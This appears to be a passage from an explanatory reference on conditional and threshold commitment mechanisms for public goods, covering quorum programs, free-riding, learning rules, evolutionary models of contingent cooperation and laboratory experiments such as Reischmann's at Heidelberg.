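In this game, a single offer conditioned on the total can therefore support every outcome that more elaborate functions can. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos let each player make two such offers. The second offer adds no equilibrium outcomes, but it helps players who adjust their offers over time reach better outcomes.

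Minimum matching loses more when players differ. If the three countries in the last example match one another's increases, country 2 stops at an increase of 3, and the payoffs are 9.3, 13.1 and 19.0. Country 2 would reject an increase of 4 by everyone because its payoff would fall to 12.6. But all three countries would gain if country 3 added 4.5 and the other two added 4, which would give payoffs of 10.0, 13.4 and 19.3. A rule that requires equal increases does not allow this offer.

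Functions can also refer to particular players, although Oechssler warns that this would require "very detailed and long lists of conditions". Naming players is useful when they contribute different things. Heitzig illustrates this with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where governments made 22 demands of one another before agreeing on a package. Eight commitments would have produced the same result, and two of them needed no conditions.

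The other six form a closed chain. The United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth, and Germany would stimulate growth if Britain cut tariffs. Britain would cut tariffs if Japan raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus, Japan's growth depended on Canada's, and Canada's depended on the United States. If any government withdrew its conditional commitment, the whole chain would fail. Heitzig thinks this would plausibly have been an equilibrium, but does not claim to know the governments' preferences well enough to prove it.

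### Slack and who gets to use it

With step functions, even a small mistake can end all contributions. In the equilibrium with contributions from 0.5 down to 0.1, each player requires a total of 1.5. If the first player gives 0.49 by mistake, the total comes to 1.49 and everyone's contribution falls to zero. Players could avoid this by accepting slightly less than they hope for, but the others can then exploit this allowance.

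Suppose all five players aim for a full unit each, and each program contributes as long as every other player gives at least 0.9. A player who cuts their contribution to 0.9 gets 2.06 and leaves the others with 1.96. The others have the same incentive, so all five end up giving 0.9 and getting 1.9. Nobody gains by going lower, because a contribution of 0.89 would stop the other four from contributing. In general, if the programs accept a shortfall of *s* from each player, each player gives exactly *s* less than the full unit.

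The limit has to be a fixed number. Suppose instead that each program gives up to 0.1 more than the lowest contribution among the others, but never more than its own cap. If everyone has a cap of 1, a player can lower theirs to 0.9 without causing the others to give less. Once all the caps are at 0.9, a player can lower theirs to 0.8, and so on. Someone always gains by undercutting a positive common level, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

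Now suppose the programs apply the same overall slack to the total, so that each contributes if the total is at least 4.5.

| Who uses the slack | Resulting total | Payoff to those who use it | Payoff to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 | – | 2.0 |
| All five, 0.1 each | 4.5 | 1.9 | – |
| One player, all 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Two players, 0.5 each | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Any division of the allowance that uses exactly 0.5 is an equilibrium, so the players have to compete for shares. A player who can commit to giving 0.5 before the others act gets the whole allowance. If two players do this at once, the total is 4, which is below what the programs require, and everyone's contribution falls to zero.

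The four-country example has slack of this kind. The countries cut 34 gigatonnes in total, but B, C and D require only 30. Country A could therefore lower its limit from 10 to 6 without losing anyone else's cuts, or B could offer 4 instead of 8, but they could not both do so. A quorum of four in a group of five creates the same slack with indivisible contributions, since one member can withhold a whole unit and the quorum does not determine which member.

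A program that responds to every shortfall, however small, leaves no free allowance. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* recommends smooth functions partly for this reason. If a recession forces one country to revise its offer, the others' obligations adjust automatically, without new legislation.

A smooth function can still produce a drastic response. Suppose all five players use indifference-curve functions with a target payoff of 2. If one player contributes 0.99, no outcome can give the other four 2 each, so they all stop contributing, just as they would with step functions.

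The size of the response therefore has to stay within limits. Let each program give 1 minus a fraction *r* of the others' combined shortfall. When one player falls short by δ, the other four respond to that player and also to one another, and each ends up giving less by

*r*δ/(1 − 3*r*)

With θ = 0.4, this deters a player from falling short if *r* is at least 3/17, or about 0.18. If *r* reaches one third, the programs' responses to one another no longer die out, and contributions fall to zero. Between these values, a player never gains by deliberately contributing less, and a mistake does limited damage.

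If *r* is 0.2, for example, and one player gives 0.9, the others each reduce their contribution to 0.95. The player who fell short gets 1.98 instead of 2, and the others get 1.93 each. If one program fails completely, the other four players still give half a unit each and get 1.3, compared with 1 under unanimity. But if three programs fail, the remaining two players give a quarter of a unit each and get 0.95, slightly less than the 1 they would have had by keeping everything.

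## Who ends up contributing when there are many equilibria?

In the five-player example, three contributors are enough to break even, which leaves room for two free-riders. Each contributor then gets 1.2 and each free-rider gets 2.2. Since 2.2 is also more than the 2 that everyone gets under full contribution, all five players would prefer to be one of the two free-riders. The equilibrium conditions do not determine which players free-ride.

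In general, the number of players who can free-ride is *n* minus the break-even quorum, but too many can easily try. If three of the five refuse to contribute, the other two cannot break even, and everyone ends with 1. This is also the usual result when players decide at random whether to join a quorum of 3. A group does better if something other than chance separates contributors from free-riders, such as the order in which players commit, the rules for taking part, or experience from earlier rounds.

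### Committing first

Suppose the five players submit threshold programs one at a time. Everyone sees the programs already submitted, and nobody can change theirs later. If player 1 submits "never", the other four could still contribute with a quorum of 4 and get 1.6 each. But player 2 does better by submitting "never" as well, because players 3, 4 and 5 would still rather contribute and get 1.2 each than end with 1. Player 3 can't gain by doing the same, because the last two players would get only 0.8 each by contributing. So the first two players free-ride and the last three contribute.

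Players 1 and 2 could also prevent free riding by both submitting a quorum of 5. Any later refusal would then leave only two willing players, so the last three would contribute and everyone would get 2. However, once player 1 has submitted a quorum of 5, player 2 gains by refusing. Player 1's condition then fails, the last three players contribute on their own, and players 1 and 2 get 2.2 each.

With a sixth player and the same θ of 0.4, all six contribute. If player 1 refuses, players 2 and 3 refuse too, as early players do in the group of five, and each of the three gets 2.2. They would each get 2.4 if everyone contributed, so they prefer to submit a quorum of 6, and none of the last three players can then gain by refusing. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the outcome for groups of five to nine when each player anticipates how later players will respond.

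| Players | Free-riders | Contributors | Payoff to a free-rider | Payoff to a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | – | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | – | 3.6 |

Refusing first benefits a player only if it does not lead too many others to refuse. In a group of seven, player 1 can refuse safely because the other six will all contribute, but in a group of six, the same refusal would leave only three contributors.

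If players can contribute any amount, the first to commit can also demand an unequal division. In the two-player game with θ = 0.6, the first player could offer two thirds of a unit on condition that the second gives a full unit. The second player would get 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, the same as by refusing, so they would accept an offer slightly above two thirds. The first player would get about 1.33, compared with 1.2 if both gave everything. Boadway and colleagues find that two countries can reach an efficient outcome even if only one can commit, although they then share the cost differently than if both could.

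*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* raises the same concern about climate laws. Countries with faster legislatures might gain an advantage by passing their conditional offers first. Countries that already cut emissions unconditionally may be at a disadvantage, because they have less left to offer.

### Deciding whether to take part

Players may also have to decide whether to join before the group sets its terms. Suppose in the five-player example, those who join choose a common quorum after seeing who else has joined. If at least three have joined, they set the quorum at their own number and all contribute, and otherwise nobody contributes.

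| Others who take part | Payoff from taking part | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Players gain by staying out until only three participants remain, and this holds in larger groups as long as θ stays at 0.4. In a group of 100, 97 players would stay out and get 2.2 each, although full contribution would give everyone 40. A group of six, which reaches full contribution when players commit in sequence, would also have only three participants. Here a player who stays out does not expect anyone else to follow.

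In the five-player example, a quorum of five avoids the problem if the group fixes it beforehand and cannot lower it after someone stays out.

Dixit and Olson use a two-stage game of this kind to question the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. They argue that an agreement is fully voluntary only if people can also choose whether to join the bargaining. Outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and they outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

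*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (2008) extends a result that Saijo and Yamato first published in 1999. Economists had designed many mechanisms that lead participants to an efficient amount of a public good, but they had assumed that everyone must participate. Saijo and Yamato let people stay out and still use the good. They study Lindahl mechanisms, which charge each participant a personal price per unit, chosen so that all participants want the same amount.

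In one of their examples, two players start with 3 and 4 units of money. Each player's payoff is the money they keep plus a benefit from the good, which is 2 × ln(amount) for player 1 and 3 × ln(amount) for player 2.

| Who takes part | Amount of the good | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only player 1 | 2 | 2.39 | 6.08 |
| Only player 2 | 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 |

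Each player would rather stay out if the other takes part. If neither takes part, the good is not provided, which is worse for both than taking part alone. The two players therefore compete to be the one who stays out.

Whether staying out pays depends on what a player expects the others to do. Saijo and Yamato find a critical number of other non-participants, above which a player prefers to join. If *n* players all value the good logarithmically and equally, a player who expects *t* others to stay out too does better by staying out when

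(*n* − 1 − *t*)/*n* > 1/e ≈ 0.37

In a group of five, a player would therefore join only if they expected that staying out would make at least three of the other four stay out too. In a group of 100, they would have to expect this of at least 63 of the other 99. In the linear game with θ = 0.4, two others are enough at any group size, because each missing unit lowers everyone's benefit by the same 0.4. With a logarithmic benefit, the first few contributors supply most of the value, so losing the rest matters less.

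The type of good also matters. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast Saijo and Yamato's result with models in which the group either provides the good or does not. Those models have efficient equilibria that no group of players can improve on by deviating together. In these models, as in the bridge example, each participant can be pivotal without a quorum.

The number of players matters too. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen study players who negotiate contracts instead of using a given mechanism. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient, but with more than two and voluntary participation, in some situations none is. In the linear game with two players, for example, θ must exceed one half, so the break-even quorum is always 2 and there are no free places. With three players and θ = 0.6, two contributors can break even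 without the third.

A group may therefore end up with an agreement that covers only some of its members. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, show that this can happen in equilibrium even when players can create an institution that punishes members for free-riding. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* finds that an efficient mechanism may also supply less of the good on average than ordinary voluntary contributions, because each player is less likely to take part.

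### Reischmann's learning model

If a group plays the quorum game repeatedly, its members can adjust to one another. In Reischmann's learning model, all players can change their quorums in every round. A player may switch to any quorum that meets two conditions:

- The player would be at least as well off as in the last round if nobody else changed their quorum.
- The quorum is unexploitable, so the others cannot use it to make the player contribute in an outcome worse than the present one.

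The first condition alone predicts very little. When the other players' quorums are fixed, a player's choice of quorum can lead to only two outcomes, so many quorums are equally good. Players could drift among them until the group had passed through every possible combination of quorums. The second condition stops contributors from drifting towards quorums that would let others withdraw.

Reischmann proves that an outcome is stable under this process if and only if it is Pareto-efficient and everyone who values the good prefers it to zero contributions. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In the five-player example, the stable combinations are (5, 5, 5, 5, 5), (4, 4, 4, 4, 6) and (3, 3, 3, 6, 6), in any order.

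An outcome where nobody contributes is not stable, because a player can switch from "never" to a quorum of 3, 4 or 5 without risking a payoff below 1. If each player picked one of these four options at random, there would be about a 34% chance of contributions starting in any given round.

Contributions can fall along the way. Suppose all five players choose a quorum of 3. They all contribute, but each could get 2.6 by withdrawing. In the next round, each player may either switch to "never" or protect themselves with a quorum of 5. If one switches to "never" and the other four choose 5, contributions fall to zero and the group has to start again. Since there are only finitely many combinations of quorums, the group eventually reaches a stable one.

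Inefficient outcomes are unstable because the players who would gain from a change can prepare for it without risk. In Reischmann's example, θ = 0.6, players 1, 2 and 3 contribute with a quorum of 3, and players 4 and 5 never contribute. The table shows the payoffs if each player starts with one unit.

| Quorums of players 4 and 5 | Contributors | Payoff to players 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff to players 4 and 5 |
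|---|---|---|---|
| Both "never" | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| One 5, one "never" | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Both 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Player 4 loses nothing by switching to a quorum of 5, because the outcome stays the same unless player 5 also switches. Once both have switched, all five contribute and everyone is better off.

The same move fails when θ is 0.4. Full contribution would then give players 4 and 5 only 2 each, compared with the 2.2 they get by free-riding. A quorum of 5 is exploitable for them, so they keep refusing. Moving from three contributors to five would raise the sum of payoffs from 8 to 10, but Pareto efficiency does not require this move, because players 4 and 5 would each lose 0.2. The three contributors would gain 0.8 each and could easily compensate them, but the quorum mechanism does not include payments.

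Pareto efficiency still limits the number of free-riders. If *j* non-contributors join together, each gives up 1 and gains θ*j*, so they benefit when θ*j* is above 1. With θ = 0.4, any three non-contributors gain by joining, so a stable outcome has at most two free-riders, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 100, at least 98 players contribute, which is far better than the participation game, where 97 stay out. However, Reischmann's result does not show how long the group would take to reach a stable outcome.

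When players can contribute any amount, allowing each only one offer may leave them stuck at low contributions. Suppose each of the five offers 0.1 if the total is at least 0.5, for a payoff of 1.1. A player who gives 0.2 instead gets only 1.04, because the others still give 0.1. Reischmann solves this by letting each player make two offers. One can preserve the current outcome while the other proposes a better one, such as giving a full unit if the total is 5. The second offer has no effect until all five players have made it.

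### Heitzig's learning rule

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* proposes a learning rule for players who submit conditional commitment functions. The players start with functions that offer nothing, then update one at a time. The updating player picks their favorite outcome among those the others' functions allow and submits a new function that supports it. That function can be a step function, an indifference-curve function or something in between.

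Heitzig's first result is that the outcome is in the core, so no group could do better on its own, if players always submit the indifference-curve function, start from zero, and update once each in any order. The table applies this rule to the five-player example.

| Player, in order of updating | Favourite outcome on the menu | Payoff there | Final contribution | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
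| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Player 1 finds no offers from the others, so the best available payoff is 1. Player 1 then offers two thirds of the others' total contribution, which keeps that payoff at 1. If player 2 gave one unit, player 1 would give two thirds of a unit, but player 2 would still get back less than that one unit, so player 2 makes the same offer as player 1.

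These two offers reinforce each other. When player 3 gives half a unit, players 1 and 2 each give a full unit. Player 4 can benefit from those 2.5 units without contributing, and will contribute only if others give more. Finally, if player 5 gives a quarter of a unit, players 3 and 4 each add half a unit.

The result is always in the core. If it were not, some group could make all its members better off with a plan of its own. When the last member of that group updated, the plan would already have been available, because it gives the earlier members more than the payoffs they asked for and their functions therefore allow it. The last member would have chosen the plan or something at least as good, so that member could not be better off under the plan, which is a contradiction.

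Players who update early may regret it. In the example, Player 1 ends with 1.5 but would have got 2.25 by updating last. Heitzig acknowledges that this makes the rule somewhat unrealistic, since an early player will later see that a less generous offer would have led to a better deal.

If players instead commit once and for all in a known order and anticipate one another's choices, the advantage goes to the first player rather than the last. Heitzig states without proof that the outcome is then the same as under the learning rule with the order reversed. In the example, the first player to commit would therefore give only 0.25 and get 2.25.

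Heitzig's second result allows less generous offers. In each step, a randomly chosen player submits a random mixture of the step function and the indifference-curve function for their favourite outcome. If the outcomes converge, their limit is in the core with probability 1. This is because eventually all the players in turn will happen to submit mixtures very close to the indifference-curve function. If the outcomes were settling outside the core, a plan that is better for some group would then appear on the menu, and a member of that group would choose it.

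Heitzig only conjectures that the outcomes converge, and this result does not establish it. The evidence comes from 100 simulations of the three-country climate example, in which one country revised its law each year for 30 years. By the end, all but a few had come close to the core, and the final outcomes seemed to be spread across all of it. In a similar climate game, the neural-network agents in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* did clearly better than without commitments but did not reach strong equilibria. The paper tentatively attributes this to the learning algorithm being too weak.

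### Patience, information and revision

Reischmann's players look ahead far enough to avoid exploitation, but they never accept a loss now for a gain later, as a more patient player might. Suppose all five players have a quorum of 5 and one switches to "never". Everyone's payoff falls from 2 to 1 in that round. If the other four then lower their quorum to 4, the player who refused gets 2.6 in every later round. That is 0.6 more than the original 2, so two such rounds make up for the loss.

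If the others took five rounds to respond, the player would need nine rounds at 2.6 to gain overall. The others can therefore discourage refusals by delaying their response, but each of them loses 0.6 per round of delay. Full contribution is stable in Reischmann's model partly because no player in it tries refusing in this way.

The models require players to know less. Players in Reischmann's model need to see or predict the others' quorums, but they don't need to know how much others value the good. In Oechssler's version, the mechanism rewrites every player's conditions after each round to match the latest outcome and reports only the rewritten conditions. Oechssler proves that players then reach Pareto-efficient outcomes in a wide class of games, even if some players do not care what others contribute. The proof assumes that players expect others to keep the rewritten conditions, although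 everyone is free to change theirs.

Under Heitzig's rule, players also need to know only their own preferences and the functions others have submitted. But the rule assumes that they follow it instead of waiting or understating what they would accept. Heitzig leaves the effects of incomplete information to future work.

Both learning models apply only if commitments bind within a round and players can replace them between rounds. A country can amend its climate law, although each revision may take years. A smart contract that nobody can alter allows no learning after launch, so its users would have to find a good outcome beforehand. Reischmann suggests that a group could play five trial rounds and carry out the one with the highest contributions, or talk before choosing. He also argues that players have no reason to lie about their quorums, since failed coordination hurts everyone. In the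 five-player example, however, players may compete to be the first to announce that they won't contribute. If the other four believe the announcement and settle on a quorum of 4, the player who made it gains 0.6 by not contributing.

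## Can threshold programs spread when few players use them?

Reischmann's and Heitzig's learning rules describe players who choose their programs deliberately. Programs can also spread by imitation if players copy whichever ones earn the most, much as natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more offspring. A new program then has to earn at least as much as the existing ones while almost everyone else still contributes nothing.

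Biologists studied this problem in repeated games long before anyone defined program equilibrium. The strategies they studied depend on what others did in the last round, so players who start cooperating lose payoff at first. Programs that read one another can avoid most of that loss.

### Threshold strategies in repeated games

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for two players, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, extends it to larger groups. With a quorum of *t*, the strategy is:

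```
first round: contribute
later rounds:
    if at least t players contributed in the last round:
        contribute
    else:
        keep
```

If only one player in a group of five uses this strategy, that player contributes in the first round, sees that nobody else did, and stops. In the running example with θ = 0.4, the player ends the game with 0.6 less than if they had never contributed.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the same kind of strategy in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), where groups repeat a linear public goods game and threshold strategies compete with players who always defect. Suppose first that chance alone sorts a large population into groups of five. In each round after the first, using the strategy instead of defecting brings an expected gain of

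*G* = P(exactly *t* − 1 others use it) × (θ*t* − 1) − P(*t* or more others use it) × (1 − θ)

This is the same balance between being pivotal and being superfluous that applies when programs fail at random. The first round costs 1 − θ whatever the others do, so the strategy spreads only if

(number of rounds − 1) × *G* > 1 − θ

The table, calculated for this reference, applies the condition to a game of 100 rounds.

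| Quorum | Share of the population needed to start spreading | Share at which it settles | Groups that keep cooperating there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 15% | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 9% | 29% | 14% |

A quorum of 5 takes over completely once it is common enough, which requires more than a quarter of the population to use it already. Defectors cannot return, because a single defector ends cooperation in its group after one round. A quorum of 3 can start from a much smaller share, but it stalls at 29% because defectors do well in groups with three or more contributors.

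Joshi found the same trade-off with different payoffs. In one case with groups of five and an average of five rounds, the softest strategy, which keeps cooperating if at least one other player cooperated, needed a share of 4.8% to establish itself. The hardest, which requires all four others to have cooperated, needed 54.6%. Once established, the hardest could eliminate defectors, while the softest could only coexist with them.

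### Larger groups

Both problems usually get worse as groups grow. If each unit still produces a total of 2, so that θ is 2/*n*, a unanimity strategy in a 100-round game needs a starting share of 28% in groups of five, 59% in groups of ten and 78% in groups of twenty. To survive alongside defectors, a 60% quorum needs at least 42 rounds after the first in groups of five and more than 900 in groups of ten.

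The second result occurs because a lenient strategy gains on defectors only in groups that meet the quorum exactly. Joshi points out that such groups become less common as groups get larger. When half the population uses a strategy, 31% of groups of six contain exactly three users, but only 25% of groups of ten contain exactly five.

The effect of group size depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. In *Group size effects in social evolution*, Peña and Nöldeke study games in which payoffs do not depend directly on group size. They find that larger groups lower both the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to start spreading and the share at which it settles. The running example behaves this way if θ stays at 0.4 and the quorum at 3. Moving from groups of five to groups of ten lowers the share needed to start spreading from 9% to 4%, because each player has more chances to meet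 two others who use the strategy. The final share falls from 29% to 9%.

### How like meets like

Even a starting share of 4% is far more than a single newcomer. A rare strategy can do better if its users tend to end up in the same groups, which biologists call assortment. For example, relatives often live near one another and may have inherited the same behaviour. Assortment is usually measured by relatedness, *R*, which for a rare strategy is the average fraction of a user's fellow group members who also use it.

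The average number of fellow users in a user's group is not enough to predict whether a threshold strategy will spread. Suppose *R* is 0.25 in groups of five, so each user has one fellow user on average. If every user has exactly one, a unanimity strategy never succeeds. If a quarter of users have four and the rest have none, it succeeds a quarter of the time. Boyd and Schonmann explain in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (2019) that whether the strategy spreads therefore depends on how groups form.

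In Boyd and Richerson's 1988 model, each of the other group members uses the strategy independently with probability *R*. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) summarises the model's prediction that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

Assuming independence made the prediction too pessimistic. Relatedness arises because families stay in the same place, so if one neighbour shares a player's strategy, the others are more likely to share it too. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, derive the odds that band members share a strategy when small bands are drawn from larger communities that exchange few members. With relatedness *R* = 0.1 and bands of five, when users are rare, a user's four bandmates are all users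 too 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.01% under independence.

The next table shows how many rounds after the first a rare strategy needs before it earns more than defection. It applies both assumptions to the running example, again with *R* = 0.1.

| Quorum | Members join independently | Communities exchange few members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 21 |
| 4 | 195 | 50 |
| 5 | more than 4,400 | 315 |

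A quorum of 2 does not spread under either assumption, however long the game lasts, because when a group has exactly two contributors, each of them loses 0.2 every round. Boyd and colleagues likewise find that a quorum of 3 never spreads in groups of ten where each unit contributed produces a total of 2, because contributors break even only if there are at least five of them.

### Schonmann and Boyd's rule

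For large groups, Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, give a formula that needs only a few quantities. Let *u* be the fraction of the group that must cooperate for the strategy to continue. When the strategy is rare, the chance that one of its users is in a group with enough others is

chance = (1 − *u*)ᵃ, where *a* = 1/*R* − 1

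Users in such groups gain in every round, and the others lose once. If the gain is what a cooperator earns per round when the group just meets the threshold, the strategy spreads when

number of rounds > (first-round loss / gain per round) × (1 − chance)/chance

The last factor is the odds against meeting the threshold. If *R* is 0.07 and the threshold is 20% of the group, the chance of meeting it is about 5%, and the odds against are 18 to 1. With equal gains and losses, the strategy then needs more than 18 rounds. If the threshold is 50%, it needs more than 10,015.

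The formula can also be turned around to show how much assortment a strategy needs. For 100 rounds with equal gains and losses, it gives:

| Fraction of the group that must cooperate | Relatedness needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

The last value is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes low relatedness. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates of relatedness among human foragers, about 0.01 and 0.07. At the higher estimate, a strategy could spread in 100 rounds with a threshold of up to 29% of the group, but at the lower one, the limit is about 5%.

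Schonmann and Boyd also assume that groups are large, that few members migrate, and that the game has only a small effect on how many offspring people have. In their simulations, with groups of 80 to 200, the formula was usually close to the number of rounds the strategy needed. In one case the formula gave 9.0 rounds and the simulation gave 7.7. In the least accurate case, the formula gave 31.1 and the simulation gave 42.7.

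Successful groups must also have room to grow or to send members elsewhere. If local crowding cancels the benefits of cooperation, cooperators still give up what they contribute, and in the worst case no number of rounds is enough for the program to spread. The formula allows for partial crowding by reducing the gain per round.

Strategies with low thresholds can start to spread when few players use them, but they leave most people free-riding. Schonmann and Boyd compare this outcome to public radio in the United States, where a small fraction of listeners pay for everyone. Among the Turkana of East Africa, by contrast, virtually all men take part in warfare, though no formal authority compels them. Schonmann and Boyd think coordinated punishment explains such cases better, because a small number of punishers can be enough to make everyone else contribute.

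### What changes when programs can read one another

A threshold program does not need a trial round to find out who else will contribute. If its quorum is 3 or more and the other four players in its group never contribute, it keeps its unit and gets 1, the same as they do. It therefore has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage when it is rare.

The program earns more when enough copies meet. Three programs with a quorum of 3 in the same group get 1.2 each, while the two defectors get 2.2 each. But very few defectors benefit this way while the program is rare. If 1% of the population uses it and groups form at random, a program meets at least two other copies in about 0.06% of games, and a defector meets three or more in only 0.0004%.

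Threshold programs have no first-round loss to make up, so they spread exactly when *G* is positive. In the running example, *G* is positive however small their share, even without assortment.

| Quorum | Average gain over defecting at a 1% share | Average gain at a 10% share | Share at which the program settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0075 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.000002 | 0.0021 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 100% |

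Strict programs still have a harder start, but now because they gain so little while rare. At a 1% share, a unanimity program's payoff is so small that chance would matter far more, and the program could easily die out before five copies met. A little assortment helps a lot. With *R* = 0.1 and the same migration pattern as before, a rare program gains an average of 0.022 in a single game with a quorum of 3 and 0.0014 with a quorum of 5. The equivalent strategies in the repeated game need 21 and 315 further rounds, respectively, just to recover their first contribution.

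If reading the other programs slightly reduced a player's payoff, threshold programs would again need a minimum starting share to spread. With a reduction of 0.01 per game, a program with a quorum of 3 spreads only once about 12% of the population uses it. The minimum is 17% for a quorum of 4 and 32% for a quorum of 5.

The easiest program to establish can also keep better ones from spreading. Suppose 31% of players use programs with a quorum of 3 and the rest defect, for an average payoff of about 1.11. A newcomer with a quorum of 5 contributes only if all four others do, and then gets 2 instead of the 2.6 it would get by defecting. In every other group it does as well as a defector, so on average it does slightly worse. A newcomer with a quorum of 4 also does worse than a defector, because it contributes whenever at least three others would have contributed without it.

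Joshi describes a more hopeful possibility for repeated games, in which stricter and stricter strategies invade one after another until no defectors remain. In the running example, stricter programs would have to arrive in clusters to do this, so that enough of them meet in the same group. Five unanimity programs in one group get 2 each, well above the population's average.

### The first step in simulations

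Programs that simulate one another may still have to risk an unconditional contribution. In the simulation method described earlier, willing programs contribute with probability ε without checking anything, much as players do in the first round of a repeated game. When a lone program does this, it gives up one unit and gets back 0.4.

Its average loss is therefore 0.6ε, or 0.06 when ε is 0.1. If all the threshold programs have the same quorum, they spread when

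(1 − ε) × *G* > ε × (1 − θ)

This is the condition for a repeated game with an average of 1/ε rounds. If ε is 0.01, the first table in this section applies unchanged, so a unanimity program needs a starting share of 28% and a program with a quorum of 3 needs 9%. If ε is 0.1, the unanimity program needs 51%, and a quorum of 3 cannot spread from any share.

Making ε smaller reduces the loss but makes simulations longer. Programs that search for proofs avoid the loss, as does a central procedure that counts declared quorums.

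### Partial transparency

A program may have only partial information about another program. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues reported simulations of a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which they varied how much eight programs could learn about their opponents, and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Greater transparency generally increased cooperation, and above a critical level of transparency every simulated population reached full cooperation. These results do not settle the many-player case, because two cooperative programs always make a quorum in a two-player game, and the simulated populations started from random mixtures in which cooperative programs were not usually rare.

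## What have experiments with people and AI models found?

Laboratory experiments test what people do when they choose their own conditions and earn real money, whereas the learning and population models above assume how players change their programs. People contributed more when they could submit a quorum than when they could only choose whether to contribute. They also contributed more when the lowest proposal bound everyone than when each person made a separate pledge. But these groups had only four or five members, and a trusted computer worked out the results. Experiments with AI models have covered either two players who write programs or larger groups without programs.

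### Quorum messages

Reischmann ran the first experiment on the quorum mechanism at Heidelberg University, with 195 participants, mainly students. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 periods. In each period, everyone had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution paid 6 points to each of the five members, so θ was 0.6.

In 20 of the groups, each member chose a quorum, and the computer selected the largest consistent outcome. In the other 19 groups, members chose whether to contribute. Everyone had an on-screen calculator to try combinations of choices and could see what each member had chosen in earlier periods.

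Reischmann also varied what people knew about one another. In 15 groups, all members knew that everyone had θ = 0.6. In the other 24, each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the good and knew only their own θ. Members who got nothing from the good almost never contributed, so the second row of the table covers only those who benefited.

| What members knew | Contribution rate in the last ten periods, quorums | Contribution rate in the last ten periods, plain choice | Change from the first ten periods, quorums | Change from the first ten periods, plain choice |
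|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's θ was 0.6 | 93% | 60% | rose | fell |
| Only their own θ, which was 0.6 or 0 | 81% | 53% | no clear change | fell |

If quorums made no difference, gaps this large would arise less than 1% of the time. But the gaps appeared only after the early periods, when groups with quorums contributed about as much as groups without them. This limits how far the result applies to program games, which people play only once, because these participants had up to 20 attempts with the same four partners.

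Repetition could also have raised contributions by itself, because people may contribute to keep their partners' goodwill. The last period helps separate the two effects, since goodwill has no value then but a pivotal member still loses by withdrawing. When everyone knew that θ was 0.6, contributions in the quorum groups held up through the last period, which suggests that the quorums were sustaining them.

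When members knew only their own θ, contributions in the quorum groups dropped sharply at the end, even more than in the groups without quorums. Reischmann attributes this partly to mistakes. In addition, some groups had reached high contributions without reaching an equilibrium, so a member could gain by withdrawing alone. When more than one member withdrew, contributions usually collapsed.

### Did people behave as the learning model predicts?

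Reischmann's learning model predicts that groups will settle on efficient outcomes. With five members and θ = 0.6, the efficient outcomes are those in which four or five members contribute. When everyone knew that θ was 0.6, 92% of the quorum groups' outcomes were efficient, including every outcome in the last four periods. With private information, 75% were efficient.

Reischmann counted a group as settled if it had the same outcome in at least four of the last five periods. Fourteen of the 20 groups with quorums settled, all on an efficient outcome. Only eight of the 19 groups without quorums settled, four of them on an efficient outcome.

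The model was less accurate at describing individual choices. It assumes that the quorum a person chooses would not have lowered their last payoff and cannot be exploited by others. More than 90% of choices met the first condition, but only 41% met both when everyone knew that θ was 0.6, and 53% did when information was private. People showed little sign of learning to protect themselves as they played.

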